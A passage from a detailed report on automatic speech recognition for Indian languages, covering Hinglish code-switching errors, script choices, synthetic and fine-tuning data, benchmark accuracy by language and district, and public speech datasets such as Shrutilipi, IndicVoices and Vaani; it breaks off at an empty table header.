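| like | Urdu | 39 of 39 | لکے | the letters *l*, *k*, *e* |
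| normally | Bengali | 44 of 46 | নর্মালয় | "normaloy" |
| design | Hindi | 24 of 24 | डिज़ैन | "design" with a wrong vowel |

"Costing" for "question" is a different word, but the errors in "like", "normally" and "design" seem to have a different cause. Those outputs follow the English spelling instead of the sound, as if the system had recognised the English word and then converted it letter by letter. Josh Talks doesn't offer this explanation. If it is right, a better conversion step would fix many of these errors without any improvement in recognition, and the 28.85% overstates how often the system misrecognised words.

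Microsoft's overall error rate in these eight languages was 23.5%, so it did only somewhat worse on loanwords than on other words. In Hindi, though, its errors on loanwords stand out. Josh Talks also looked for native Hindi words that Microsoft's system often got wrong and the others didn't, and found only four.

Scribe v2's rarer fault was putting an English word into an unrelated language, such as Russian or Chinese. Josh Talks found this in all 14 languages it tested, but in only 403 clips. The system translated some words, as it did with "provide", and for others it kept the sound but changed the alphabet. In one Hindi clip "congestion" became конгешн, and in another "objection" became обjection, with the first two letters in Cyrillic and the rest in Latin. Amazon Transcribe and Saaras v3 wrote both words in Devanagari.

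### Choosing the script

Some Indian recognisers let the user choose the written form of mixed speech. The documentation for Sarvam's *Saaras* shows one spoken sentence, "my phone number is 9840950950", in several forms.

| Mode | Output |
|---|---|
| Default | मेरा फोन नंबर है 9840950950 |
| Mixed script | मेरा phone number है 9840950950 |
| Latin letters | mera phone number hai 9840950950 |

Mixed script suits people who write Hinglish that way, and it lets a company search its call transcripts for English terms. But the system has to decide whether each word is English. "Phone" is now an ordinary Hindi word, and फाइलें ("files"), which adds a Hindi plural ending to an English word, doesn't fit neatly into either script.

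Bodhan AI warns that its mixed-script mode makes occasional mistakes because it can be unclear how to format spoken numbers and similar items. It recommends the all-Devanagari form for Hindi products. Writing everything in Latin letters also avoids the choice between scripts, but Hindi has no standard spelling in Latin letters. For example, Bodhan AI's model writes कीं as "kin", while some people might prefer "keen".

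### Labelling the languages

Another remedy is to give the model more information than one language label. Trelis added a marker for mixed speech to Whisper's vocabulary. The user puts it after the usual language label, which should match the dominant script. This takes little effort, but the user has to know in advance that a recording is mixed. Assuming that every recording is mixed would be reasonable for a call centre but not for a general transcription service.

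Labels for individual words are more precise but take more work to produce. *COMI-LINGUA*, by Sheth, Beniwal and Singh, describes a dataset of more than 125,000 items of Hindi-English text, with no audio. Three bilingual annotators marked each item, in tasks that included naming the language of every word. Speech transcripts can supply the same labels without extra annotation if English words are always written in Latin letters, but the label is lost when a transcriber writes "files" as फाइल्स. The Vaani project avoids this by writing English words in both scripts, which the Indian company Shunya Labs says helped it train a Hinglish recogniser.

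Extra language information doesn't always help. *Gujarati-English Code-Switching Speech Recognition using ensemble prediction of spoken language* (2024) used predictions of the spoken language to steer the recogniser from moment to moment. Several versions made more errors on the words next to a switch, which in the example sentence would be *tīn*, "files", "upload" and *kīṁ*. A wrong guess about the language can push the recogniser towards a wrong word where recognition is already difficult. *Adapting Language Balance in Code-Switching Speech* (2025) instead accounts for language in the penalty for errors during training, so the finished model needs no extra parts.

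A developer could also run separate Hindi and English recognisers and join their output. Shunya Labs points out that this is slower and that splitting the audio deprives each model of context.

### Synthetic sentences and voices

Real mixed speech is scarce, so researchers make their own. Yan and colleagues used the following procedure for their training data.

1. Take a sentence that exists in both Hindi and English, and let a program match up the words.
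2. Choose 30% of the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs at random, and replace them with their English counterparts.
3. Have a speech generator read the result in the voice of a real Hindi speaker.
4. Discard the 5% of recordings in which the sound fits the text worst.

They did this for 16 languages paired with English. Adding the synthetic recordings to the training data cut the CER on speech from real people reading aloud from 31.8% to 26.2% for twelve language pairs, including Hindi-English. For two pairs that weren't in the synthetic data, Telugu-English and Slovak-English, the CER fell less, from 29.6% to 27.8%.

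Replacing words at random produces sentences that nobody would say, and swapping whole words won't produce forms like फाइलें ("file" with a Hindi plural ending). A language model can write more natural text, but it needs careful instructions. When Yan and colleagues gave GPT-4o a list of English words that grammatical theory would allow in each sentence, bilingual readers rated 45% of the results unnatural. That fell to 19% when the list contained words that a program predicted people would switch.

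*Improving Code-Switching Speech Recognition with TTS Data Augmentation* (2026) describes a method that generates new voices for existing transcripts, and identifies the lack of varied text as the method's main limit. Most speech generators also learn to reproduce recordings in general and aren't specifically trained to get the change of language right, according to Yeo, Li and colleagues (2026) in *Improving Code-Switching ASR with Code-Mixing Guided Synthetic Speech*. Their method uses the CMI to steer the generator towards more faithful switching, which made the synthetic speech more useful for training a Mandarin-English recogniser.

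Adding more synthetic speech doesn't always improve accuracy. *Code-switching Speech Recognition Under the Lens* (2025) added three amounts to 193 hours of real recordings. Adding 100 hours helped moderately, and the best result came from adding 247 hours, roughly as much synthetic speech as real.

### Fine-tuning on Hinglish

The most direct remedy is further training on real Hinglish. *Whisper-Hindi2Hinglish* (2026), from Oriserve, a company that makes automated agents for call centres, describes fine-tuning Whisper large-v3 on about 550 hours of noisy Hindi speech. A recogniser drafted the transcripts and people corrected them. WER fell from 61.9% to 32.4% on Common Voice, from 50.8% to 28.7% on FLEURS and from 82.6% to 60.8% on IndicVoices.

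These figures probably exaggerate the gain in recognition. Trelis tested the original Whisper large-v3 on Hindi from Common Voice and FLEURS, scored it in Devanagari and got error rates of 30.8% and 27.5%, slightly better than Oriserve's model even after fine-tuning. Oriserve's model writes Hindi in Latin letters, which allow many spellings of a word, so much of what it learned may have been one spelling style. Learning that style is useful to customers who want it, but doesn't improve recognition.

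Fine-tuning can also damage a model's existing abilities. In Trelis' comparison, the Hindi version of Whisper had a WER of 101.7% on English sentences, compared with 4.8% for the original. A rate so close to 100% suggests that the model now writes English in Devanagari.

Trelis trained that model further on Hindi and Hinglish. Its English WER fell to 6.9%, still two points higher than the original Whisper's, and its error rate on Hinglish conversation fell from 74.0% to 13.7%. Its Hindi WER on FLEURS rose slightly, from 11.6% to 12.6%.

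## Accuracy by language, dialect and district

In the August 2026 results of Voice of India, a benchmark of telephone conversations, Bodhan AI's Indic-Transcribe-core got 3.5% of words wrong in Hindi and 13.6% in Chhattisgarhi. Differences between systems are often larger than differences between languages. In Odia, the same model got 8.7% of words wrong, while Meta's Omnilingual ASR got 72.3% wrong.

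### Fifteen languages in August 2026

The table shows six of the systems in Josh Talks' August report on Microsoft's recogniser. They are scored with OIWER, which accepts any listed valid spelling. Indic-Transcribe-core, Saaras v3 and IndicConformer are Indian. Anyone can download Indic-Transcribe-core, IndicConformer and Omnilingual ASR. Each figure in the last row is the simple mean of the fifteen scores above it.

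| Language | Indic-Transcribe-core | Saaras v3 | Gemini 3 Pro | Amazon Transcribe | IndicConformer | Omnilingual ASR 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 3.5% | 3.8% | 4.7% | 4.8% | 6.1% | 9.6% |
| Bengali | 4.3% | 5.2% | 6.7% | 6.5% | 8.9% | 20.9% |
| Urdu | 5.0% | 7.5% | 6.9% | no score | 7.4% | 14.8% |
| Marathi | 5.7% | 6.5% | 8.8% | 7.7% | 10.7% | 24.5% |
| Kannada | 7.4% | 8.8% | 14.0% | 10.9% | 16.0% | 35.0% |
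| Assamese | 8.2% | 9.1% | 17.0% | no score | 10.8% | 23.9% |
| Punjabi | 8.3% | 8.6% | 12.7% | 12.3% | 12.8% | 31.8% |
| Odia | 8.7% | 11.1% | 17.9% | 13.8% | 12.2% | 72.3% |
| Tamil | 9.0% | 9.1% | 11.7% | 12.3% | 16.0% | 40.6% |
| Gujarati | 9.2% | 9.7% | 13.4% | 13.8% | 15.5% | 31.9% |
| Maithili | 11.3% | 14.2% | 20.3% | no score | 15.4% | 44.6% |
| Telugu | 11.4% | 13.5% | 18.4% | 13.9% | 19.8% | 48.6% |
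| Malayalam | 11.5% | 12.2% | 16.3% | 20.6% | 20.9% | 48.8% |
| Bhojpuri | 13.3% | 17.9% | 15.3% | 27.5% | 30.1% | 26.3% |
| Chhattisgarhi | 13.6% | 14.0% | 13.4% | 22.4% | 24.4% | 20.7% |
| Mean | 8.7% | 10.1% | 13.2% | – | 15.1% | 33.0% |

All six models have their lowest error rate in Hindi. Indic-Transcribe-core has the lowest error rate of the six in every language except Chhattisgarhi, where Gemini 3 Pro's is 0.2 points lower. Indic-Transcribe-core's lead over Saaras v3 is very small in Tamil and Hindi but 4.6 points in Bhojpuri.

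The model card that Bodhan AI published in September gives Indic-Transcribe-core the same fifteen scores and the same average, 8.7%. Its averages for two other models don't match their individual scores. The card lists an average of 10.7% for Saaras v3, but the fifteen scores average 10.1%. For Omnilingual ASR it lists 44.5%, but the scores average 33.0%. The card doesn't explain these differences. Based on the individual scores, Indic-Transcribe-core leads Saaras v3 by an average of 1.4 points, rather than the 2.0 points implied by the listed averages. The averages for Bodhan AI's other model, Indic-Transcribe-flex, are also inconsistent. Analytics Vidhya's *Bodhan AI Releases Four Indic Models for OCR, Translation and Speech* notes that the company's release chart lists 11.1% and the card 11.3%. The fifteen scores on the card average 10.4%.

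A simple mean gives Chhattisgarhi, with 16 million speakers, the same weight as Hindi. Weighting each score by the number of people who named that language as their mother tongue in the 2011 census lowers Indic-Transcribe-core's average to about 6.8%.

A newer model from Chariot, a lab founded by former Google DeepMind and Meta researchers, may be more accurate still. Odisha Diary's *Homegrown AI lab Chariot’s new speech model outperforms Google, ElevenLabs* (2026) carries the lab's October announcement. Chariot says the model transcribes speech as it arrives, yet makes fewer errors in the ten most spoken Indian languages than rivals that receive the whole recording first. The model isn't in the August table, so its place in this ranking is unknown.

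### What changed after April

Josh Talks released its first results in February 2026, as the India AI Impact Summit opened in New Delhi, according to The Mainstream's *Global AI systems face challenges understanding Indian languages and dialects* (2026). In those results, OpenAI's transcription models had an error rate of over 55%, NCN's *Global speech AI struggles to understand India* reports.

In the April paper, Sarvam Audio had the lowest mean error rate, at 13.9%, but every system exceeded 20% in at least one language. *Voice of India* describes 20% as a threshold often associated with practical usability. Sarvam Audio exceeded it in Bhojpuri (20.9%) and Maithili (24.8%). In August, Indic-Transcribe-core and Saaras v3 were below 20% in all fifteen languages.

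Some of this progress probably reflects the change in the test between the two releases, since even IndicConformer's mean error rate fell from 19.0% to 15.1%. A fairer measure of progress is the leader's advantage over IndicConformer within each release:

| Language | April: Sarvam Audio's errors compared with IndicConformer's | August: Indic-Transcribe-core's errors compared with IndicConformer's |
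|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 39% fewer | 43% fewer |
| Tamil | 29% fewer | 44% fewer |
| Telugu | 23% fewer | 42% fewer |
| Kannada | 24% fewer | 54% fewer |
| Mean of 15 languages | 27% fewer | 43% fewer |

The best systems improved more in these three southern languages than in Hindi. In April, Josh Talks had concluded that the gap between Hindi and the South was "structural, not a tuning problem". The gap narrowed over the next four months, but Indic-Transcribe-core still makes two to three times as many errors in the Dravidian languages as in Hindi.

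### Languages a system doesn't support

Some high error rates, and all the blanks, have a simple cause. The developer hasn't built the system for that language.

Josh Talks lists seven of the fifteen languages as unsupported by Microsoft's main recogniser: Assamese, Gujarati, Kannada, Maithili, Odia, Punjabi and Telugu. They are the mother tongues of about 280 million people. New systems can be just as limited. Meta's Muse Voice Transcribe, from September 2026, natively supports five Indian languages, according to IANS's *Meta launches 'Muse Voice Transcribe' with native support for five Indian languages* (2026). An average over only the supported languages hides these gaps, and can make a system with narrow coverage look better than one that attempts every language.

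The benchmark's rules were more lenient for Bhojpuri and Chhattisgarhi. If a system had no setting for the variety, the language was specified in a written instruction where possible. Otherwise the system was run on its Hindi setting, because the census counts both varieties under Hindi. Some of the scores in these two rows therefore show how well a Hindi recogniser transcribes Bhojpuri or Chhattisgarhi. Amazon's error rate rises from 4.8% in Hindi to 27.5% in Bhojpuri.

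IndicConformer's results give an idea of how much accuracy depends on whether a model supports the language. Bhojpuri and Maithili are closely related languages spoken in and around Bihar. IndicConformer supports Maithili, which is a scheduled language, but not Bhojpuri, which isn't. Its error rate is 15.4% in Maithili and 30.1% in Bhojpuri. Indic-Transcribe-core supports both, and its error rates are 11.3% in Maithili and 13.3% in Bhojpuri. Part of the gap between IndicConformer's two rates may come from the reference transcripts, since the Maithili ones were edited from its output.

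In a typical result from the ElevenLabs report by Josh Talks, a Bhojpuri speaker says हाँ मैथिली जवारी दरभंगा के (*hāṁ maithilī javārī darbhaṅgā ke*), roughly "yes, Maithili, from around Darbhanga". Scribe v2's transcript begins हाँ मैं इसलिए कह रहा हूं (*hāṁ maiṁ islie kah rahā hūṁ*), "yes, that's why I'm saying". This opening is correct Hindi, but the clip's error rate is 140%. Microsoft's system sometimes writes 36 when speakers name their own language, छत्तीसगढ़ी (*chhattīsgaṛhī*), because *chhattīs* is Hindi for thirty-six.

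### Too little training data

All systems in the table transcribed the same recordings, so a language can't be impossibly hard if one of them transcribes it well. The clearest case is Odia, where Omnilingual ASR gets 72.3% of words wrong, Gemini 3 Pro 17.9% and Indic-Transcribe-core 8.7%. In Odia and Assamese, Indic-Transcribe-core makes about half as many errors as Gemini, most likely because Indian developers had far more speech data in these languages.

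But in Bhojpuri it makes only 13% fewer errors than Gemini, and in Chhattisgarhi it makes slightly more. Public datasets now have over 1,000 hours of transcribed speech in each of these languages, so a shortage of recordings is becoming a weaker explanation for these results, at least for developers who use those datasets.

### Long words

Tamil, Telugu, Kannada and Malayalam build long words by adding one ending after another, which linguists call agglutination. A Tamil speaker in one of the sample clips says போட்டிகள்ல (*pōṭṭikaḷla*), "in competitions", which combines *pōṭṭi* ("competition"), *kaḷ* (plural) and *la* ("in"). Hindi uses two words for the same thing, प्रतियोगिताओं में (*pratiyogitāoṁ meṁ*). If a recogniser mishears only the part that means "in", it gets one of the two Hindi words wrong, but the whole Tamil word wrong.

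Word endings also increase the number of different words, so each appears less often in training. The benchmark has seven languages with similar amounts of speech, which allows a rough comparison. The word counts come from Josh Talks' April report and the error rates from August.

| Language | Hours | Different words | Indic-Transcribe-core's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 46.9 | 26,278 | 3.5% |
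| Bengali | 50.4 | 41,333 | 4.3% |
| Gujarati | 44.8 | 43,006 | 9.2% |
| Marathi | 48.6 | 46,280 | 5.7% |
| Telugu | 51.7 | 74,199 | 11.4% |
| Tamil | 53.4 | 80,426 | 9.0% |
| Malayalam | 45.1 | 82,996 | 11.5% |

Malayalam speakers used three times as many different words as Hindi speakers in slightly less time. Error rates mostly rise with vocabulary size, though Gujarati is a clear exception.

Long words probably explain part of the gap between Hindi and the southern languages, but a language with long words can still have a low error rate. Kannada builds its words in the same way, and Indic-Transcribe-core has a lower error rate in Kannada (7.4%) than in Punjabi, Odia or Gujarati, which are Indo-Aryan. Word structure also can't explain why Omnilingual ASR makes more than four times as many errors in Malayalam as Indic-Transcribe-core, because both were tested on the same words. Comparing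 character error rates across languages would show how much of the gap comes from the way WER counts long words.

### Variation within a language

Once a system supports a language and has plenty of data for it, local variation may account for many of the remaining errors. This variation is probably important in Bhojpuri and Chhattisgarhi. Spelling is also less settled in these two than in Hindi, so the benchmark's lists of accepted spellings may lack some valid ones.

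An average for a whole language can hide this variation. If five in six Tamil speakers had an error rate of 10% and the sixth had 70%, the average would be 20%, though no speaker would have that rate. Josh Talks makes the same point with error rates of 60 to 80% for Tamil speakers in Tirunelveli and Kanyakumari, but presents these rates as possible, not measured.

### From 4% to 44% by district

For its map of India, *Voice of India* averaged the error rates of four systems over all the languages recorded in each district. These averages range from about 4% in Nainital, in the Himalayan foothills, to about 44% in Mannarakkat, in Kerala (probably Mannarkkad, a town in Palakkad district). Most districts in Uttar Pradesh, Delhi, Haryana, Rajasthan and Madhya Pradesh are below 10%. Kerala, inland Karnataka and northern Bihar have the highest rates.

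The map mostly shows which languages people speak. The best system in April had an error rate of 18.9% in Malayalam and 5.0% in Hindi, so a district in Kerala would show a high error rate even if its residents were no harder to transcribe than other Malayalam speakers. The map also depends on the choice of systems. The paper doesn't name the four systems, and the eight with scores in all fifteen languages had Malayalam error rates from 18.9% to 167.8%.

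The published district figures also conflict. Josh Talks gives 44% for both Chhapra (Bihar) and Mannarakkat, and 38.5% for Gorakhpur (Uttar Pradesh). It calls the chart that includes Chhapra and Gorakhpur "illustrative".

The August report on ElevenLabs maps Hindi alone, so its district figures exclude other languages. On 389 clips from Hindi speakers native to Gorakhpur, Scribe v2's error rate was 5.8%, almost the same as its 5.9% for Hindi overall. Its rate for Bhojpuri, which many people around Gorakhpur speak, was 17.6%. The high April figure for the district therefore probably reflects Bhojpuri speech more than the way people there speak Hindi.

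### How much is chance?

Districts have about 72 Hindi clips on average. Josh Talks left out districts with fewer than 20 clips, and Scribe v2's error rates in the remaining 238 districts ranged from 2.4% to 12.1%.

Small samples could produce much of that range. A clip has roughly 14 words, so 20 clips have about 280. If a district's true error rate were the national 5.9%, its measured rate would fall between about 3% and 9% in 19 cases out of 20, and with 238 districts, a few will fall outside that range by chance. The range is also too narrow, because it treats every word as independent, while one mumbling speaker or bad connection can cause errors in several clips. State averages, which use more clips, vary only from about 4.5% to 6.5%.

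Scribe v2's error rate in Sonipat, Haryana, is harder to dismiss. It was 9.45% on 133 clips, above the range of about 5% to 7% given by the same calculation, while Saaras v3 had 5.69% on the same audio. Scribe v2 also did at least 3.4 points worse than the best available system in five nearby districts, which suggests that it has trouble with Haryanvi, the local variety of Hindi. But three of those five had only 29 to 38 clips, and the six districts seem to have been selected for the report partly because their gaps were large. Other parts of Haryana, such as Fatehabad (4.10%) and Ambala (4.58%), had lower error rates than the national figure.

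### Speakers far from home

Speech recognition can be much less accurate for people who live outside their language's region. *Voice of India* found error rates of 55 to 65% for Chhattisgarhi speakers in Tamil Nadu in April, when Gemini 3 Pro's error rate for Chhattisgarhi as a whole was 17.2%.

This figure needs confirmation because the group in Tamil Nadu must be very small. The benchmark has 349 Chhattisgarhi speakers from 67 districts, or about five per district. The paper doesn't give the group's size or explain why moving would make someone so much harder to transcribe. The speakers may have mixed in Tamil words or had poor connections, or some clips may have been labeled with the wrong language. A useful follow-up would record a few hundred migrants along with people from their home districts.

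### Hindi as a second language

The Hindi speakers in Voice of India come from fourteen states and union territories, mostly in the north. Many other Indians speak Hindi with an accent from another first language. Javed, Nawale and colleagues made Lahaja, a test set for these speakers, and presented it at the Interspeech conference in 2024. It has 12.5 hours of read and unscripted Hindi from 132 speakers in 83 districts.

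Existing systems did poorly on Lahaja when it was released. Error rates were higher for speakers from the South and the North-East, especially when the speech contained many names and specialist terms. A system's Hindi score on Voice of India may therefore overstate its accuracy for a Tamil or Assamese speaker using Hindi at work. Shunya Labs reports that its model, fine-tuned on recordings from the Vaani project, clearly beat existing models on Lahaja.

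### Tribal languages

Far less accuracy data is available for India's tribal languages. All fifteen languages in Voice of India are Indo-Aryan or Dravidian, so the benchmark does not measure accuracy on Santali, Bodo or any other Austro-Asiatic or Tibeto-Burman language.

Some recognisers support tribal languages. Indic-Transcribe-core covers Santali, which it writes in the Ol Chiki script, as well as Bodo and Bhili, a tribal language of western India with about 10 million speakers. But Bodhan AI's model card gives no error rate for any of the three. The card does give a score for Chhattisgarhi, which isn't on the list of supported languages. Until someone publishes results for a supported tribal language, users can safely assume only that the software accepts it as a setting.

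### Gender, age and income

Accuracy differed less between groups of speakers than between languages. *Voice of India* reports that systems did slightly better on women's speech than on men's, with a gap of 3.1 to 4.3 percent. They also did slightly better on speakers over 45 than on those aged 18 to 22. Error rates were slightly higher for people with higher incomes, perhaps because they mixed in more English. For Gemini 3 Pro and Sarvam Audio, error rates varied by less than 2 percent across income groups.

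The gender gap may be larger than it sounds. Josh Talks describes what seems to be the same result as a 19 to 21% "male-speaker penalty". Both figures can be right if the paper means percentage points, since four points is a fifth of a 20% error rate. In August, Scribe v2 did better on women's Hindi than on men's in most of the 176 districts with enough speakers of each sex, by a median of 1.55 points. In Dehradun its error rate was 3.9% for women and 10.2% for men, while in Delhi the median gap was close to zero.

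Josh Talks suspects that Indian training data contains more female speech, but gives no figures. It also says that the men and women spoke identical content, which can't be true of unscripted conversations. The men may have talked about different topics or spoken more casually. Recording quality doesn't fully explain the gap between men and women, because Josh Talks found it at every level of quality and every clip length.

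The results for age and income cover only people who joined an online community and recorded themselves on a smartphone. The sample excludes elderly people without smartphones, who might depend most on a voice service.

### Noise, speed and short clips

Poor sound raised error rates for every system, but choosing a better system could more than make up for it. According to Josh Talks, Sarvam Audio got 5.24% of words wrong on the noisiest quarter of the Hindi clips in August, less than the 6.49% that Microsoft's recogniser got wrong on the cleanest quarter.

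Speaking rate mattered less. In April, IndicConformer's error rate was 24.75% at moderate speeds and about 27.5% for both slow and very fast speech. Slow speech may be harder to recognize because people who speak slowly are often hesitating.

Very short clips are a bigger problem because they give a recogniser little context. *Voice of India* reports that Microsoft's error rate was 18.59% on clips under two seconds and 10.90% on those over five. Amazon's was also much higher on the shorter clips. Both Microsoft figures are well below the 29.4% that its system averaged across its eight languages in April, so they must come from a different selection of clips, and only the direction of the difference is reliable. The paper's figures for Amazon and Microsoft don't support Josh Talks's claim that clips over five seconds are also harder than those of two to five seconds.

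Clip length can change how systems rank. In six languages that Josh Talks compared in August, Scribe v2 was much worse than Amazon Transcribe on clips under two seconds but overtook it at four to six seconds. Scribe v2 trailed Saaras v3 by 9.8 points on the shortest clips but by only 1.3 points on clips of 14 to 16 seconds. The results for short clips matter most for an automated phone menu, where callers mostly say "yes", "no" or the name of a town.

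## Collecting Indian speech and training on it

In October 2026, *Monsoon* reported that fine-tuning Whisper medium on about 3,500 hours of conversation per language cut its error rate on Indian speech from 57–93% to 10–16%, depending on the language. By then, developers had been building large public speech collections for several years. They took speech from radio archives, paid people for half a day of recording, and asked people to describe pictures.

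### Shrutilipi: radio news and its scripts

All India Radio, the public broadcaster, puts its news bulletins online with PDFs of the scripts. For *Effectiveness of Mining Audio and Text Pairs from Public Data* (2022), Bhogale, Raman and colleagues downloaded 72,580 of these bulletins in 12 languages, about 9,700 hours of audio, and used them to build training data without making new recordings.

The scripts and the audio seldom match exactly. Bulletins contain music and press-conference clips that aren't in the scripts, and the scripts contain headings and sometimes English translations that nobody reads out. The researchers dealt with this in four steps.

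1. **Read the script.** Text-recognition software reads the words from an image of each page, because many of the PDFs use old fonts that ordinary software can't decode.
2. **Transcribe the audio roughly.** An existing recogniser writes out what it hears and notes the time of each character.
3. **Line up the two texts.** A program matches them across the whole bulletin, using a method that biologists developed for comparing proteins. A matching character earns 10 points, a mismatch or gap costs 5, and the program looks for the alignment with the highest total.
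4. **Cut and filter.** The program cuts the audio at sentence boundaries and keeps a sentence if its script and its rough transcript are similar enough.

The measure of similarity is

Δ = 1 − LD / (|*r*| + |*p*|)

where *r* is the sentence in the script, *p* is the rough transcript, LD is the number of character corrections needed to turn one into the other, and the bars stand for length in characters. Suppose the newsreader says the earlier example sentence, "I have to go to Delhi tomorrow morning", and the old recogniser hears "cat" for "Delhi" and misses the last word. That takes 3 corrections, and the texts have 22 and 20 characters, so Δ is 1 − 3/42, or 0.93. The researchers kept everything from 0.8 upwards. The sentence therefore goes into the training data, with the correct script as its transcript.

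A cut-off of 0.8 is quite loose. If the two texts are equally long, it lets through sentences in which 40% of the characters differ. It produced the 6,457-hour dataset named Shrutilipi, while a cut-off of 0.95 would have left 3,239 hours. Human evaluators found fewer mistakes in the stricter subset, but the full set trained a better recogniser. Averaged over seven Hindi tests, the word error rate (WER) was 18.8% without Shrutilipi, 14.4% with the stricter subset and 13.5% with the full set.

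Having more speech probably explains part of this. The strict filter may also throw away useful sentences, because it removes those the old recogniser did poorly on. Most of the alignment mistakes were at the beginning or end of a clip, so the words in the middle were still matched correctly.

News is a good source of names. An automatic count found about 222,000 different names of people, places and organisations in the Hindi part of Shrutilipi, compared with 766 in the Hindi data from the MUCS competition. News is a poor source of casual conversation, and VoxKitchen, a speech-data toolkit, recommends combining Shrutilipi with conversational recordings. It lists Shrutilipi's licence as CC BY 4.0, which permits commercial use with credit to the source.

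### IndicVoices: half a day's wages

Javed and colleagues went out and recorded people talking. Their first pilot, in Madurai, went badly. In a later account of the project, they recall that many people suspected fraud when asked for personal details, and that those who did take part often gave short, stiff answers.

The team then hired one or two well-connected local people in each district to explain the project and find participants. It also hired five to seven coordinators, about half of them women, to sit with participants during the recording. Participants used an app on their own phones to record most of their speech, including requests of the kind people make to a bank or a grocery service. For conversations, the team connected two participants by telephone and recorded the call.

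The project paid half a day's local wage for each session, which took between one and four hours. Recording five people for four minutes each would have cost five times as much as recording one person for twenty minutes, and most of the first few minutes went on icebreakers. The team therefore settled for 100 to 150 speakers per district, although it would have liked four to five times as many.

Participants signed a consent form after a coordinator explained the purpose, the time involved and the pay. They could skip any task. An ethics committee approved the procedure, and the team released the data under CC BY 4.0.

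Unscripted speech was hard to collect even from willing participants. Some coordinators, trying to help, wrote out whole answers for people to read aloud. Some people registered under several identities, and sometimes a relative seems to have taken over partway through. The team began checking identities with short videos, and women who didn't want to be filmed could make a live call to a female staff member instead. It also had to rewrite questions that made sense only in cities. Many villagers had never hailed a cab, so the team replaced that question with one about arranging transport for cattle or grain.

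Transcribers produced two versions of each text, one spelled as spoken and the other in standard spelling. For example, people often pronounce the Hindi word *mujhe* ("to me") as *muje*, so the first version has *muje* and the second has *mujhe*. Developers can use either, but a model trained on one version will score lower on a test that uses the other, unless the scoring accepts both.

The collection has grown a great deal since the 2024 paper. The middle row of this table comes from IndiaAI's *IIT Madras AI4Bharat and Sarvam AI launch IndicVoices*. The last row combines a December 2025 dataset listing from Javed and colleagues with the transcription total in *Monsoon*.

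| Stage | Hours recorded | Hours transcribed | Districts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 paper | 7,348 | 1,639 | 145 |
| Intermediate release | 12,000 | 3,200 | 208 |
| December 2025 | 23,700 | about 11,200 | more than 400 |

Small amounts of this speech were already useful in 2024. AI4Bharat's IndicASR was trained on only 60 hours of Malayalam, and its WER on the project's own test was 40.5%, compared with 78.2% for Google's USM. In Odia, with 75 hours, its WER was 23.4%, compared with 54.6% for Meta's MMS. IndicASR had an advantage because the test came from its own project, but a company that trains on its own customers' calls has a similar advantage.

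### Vaani: pictures, district by district

Project Vaani is a collaboration between the Indian Institute of Science, its technology park ARTPARK, and Google. It recruits speakers by district instead of by language. Coordinators show people pictures, some taken locally, and ask them to say whatever comes to mind in the language they use at home. Speakers don't have to read anything, so the method works for people who can't read and for languages without an established script.

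The rules for each district are strict:

- at least 800 speakers, aged 20 to 70, with a balance of men and women
- no more than 15 minutes of speech from any one person
- identity documents to confirm that each speaker is from the area
- transcribers from the same district as the speakers

By the time of the 2026 paper, the project had recorded 31,255 hours of speech in 105 languages from 158,441 people in 165 districts. It had transcribed 2,043 of those hours. In most districts, it transcribes only 5 to 10% of the audio so that it can spend its money on recording more people.

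Three companies (Shaip, Megdap and Karya) recorded the speech, and every speaker had to have a consent form on file. The project pays for a whole batch if less than 3% of the audio breaks the rules, and rejects the whole batch if more than 10% does. Between those limits, the company has to replace the faulty recordings. The data has the same CC BY 4.0 licence as IndicVoices. *VAANI* acknowledges that such a large collection of voices could help someone to clone or impersonate people, so the project removes personal details and gives speakers anonymous labels.

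People recorded for Vaani describe pictures in their own words, without anyone interrupting. The rules call for a quiet place with the phone no more than two feet away. Vaani adds accents and smaller languages, but the telephone conversations in IndicVoices are closer to what a call centre has to transcribe.

### Does it help to train on local speech?

Recording in hundreds of districts is expensive, and it makes sense only if speech varies enough from place to place to cause recognition errors. Basu, K J and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A study on the impact of region specific data*, using Vaani recordings from 25 districts. For each district, they fine-tuned one small Whisper model and one wav2vec 2.0 model, then tested both on speech from that district and from other districts where people spoke the same language.

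| Language | Whisper, same district | Whisper, other districts | wav2vec 2.0, same district | wav2vec 2.0, other districts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 34% | 39% | 31% | 34% |
| Bengali | 50% | 51% | 36% | 39% |
| Chhattisgarhi | 54% | 61% | 52% | 57% |
| Maithili | 65% | 75% | 65% | 71% |
| Kannada | 90% | 94% | 62% | 65% |

Every model had a higher error rate, by 1 to 10 points, on speech from districts it was not trained on. That increase is fairly small compared with the error rates in the districts used for training. Whisper hardly worked at all in Kannada, where its error rate was 90%.

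Distance predicted errors only weakly. Across all pairs of districts, the correlation between distance and WER was 0.21 for Whisper and 0.30 for wav2vec 2.0, so distance accounts for about 4% and 9% of the variation in error rates. The amount of training speech ranged from half an hour of Maithili in Bhagalpur to almost twelve hours of Bengali in Kolkata, which makes the districts harder to compare.

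*VAANI* describes a similar experiment with Hindi from nine states, in which models did better on nearby states than on distant ones. Its data was even more imbalanced, with 130 hours from Bihar and less than 5 from Andhra Pradesh.

Neither experiment included a model trained on all the places together, which is what most developers would build. The results support recording in many districts, but they don't show that each district needs its own model.

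### SraVaani: one model for 65 languages and dialects

The Vaani researchers at the Indian Institute of Science also combined the public collections to train a single recogniser. *SraVaani 1.0* describes three stages of training:

1. **Speech alone.** The model learns to identify hidden stretches of Vaani recordings, much as Meta's models do.
2. **Speech and pictures.** The model learns to match a recording with the picture the speaker was describing. This uses 11.8 million pairs and no transcripts. Two people who describe a cow in different languages push the model towards similar internal values, which may help with languages that have few transcripts.
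3. **Speech and text.** The model learns to transcribe from 30,565 hours of labelled speech, taken from 24 public datasets.

On the 17 languages used to compare the models, SraVaani averaged a WER of 28.4%, AI4Bharat's IndicConformer 30.2%, Saaras v3 33.9% and Gemini 3 Flash 39.4%. In Hindi the four were almost level, between 13.8% and 14.5%. SraVaani's lead was largest in languages such as Maithili, where it scored 27.5% and the others scored 44% or more.

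This comparison favours SraVaani. The researchers point out that its training and test recordings come from the same collections, and that the systems might rank differently on other speech. If the researchers ran Saaras v3 in its default mode, it also lost points for numbers it had heard correctly. That mode writes numbers as digits, while Vaani's transcribers spell them out, and the scoring removed only capitals and punctuation.

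The results for 44 regional and tribal varieties are more unusual, because hardly anyone else has published any. The table shows some of these results. All the test speech comes from Vaani.

| Language | Family | SraVaani 1.0 | Gemini 3 Flash | Test speech (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
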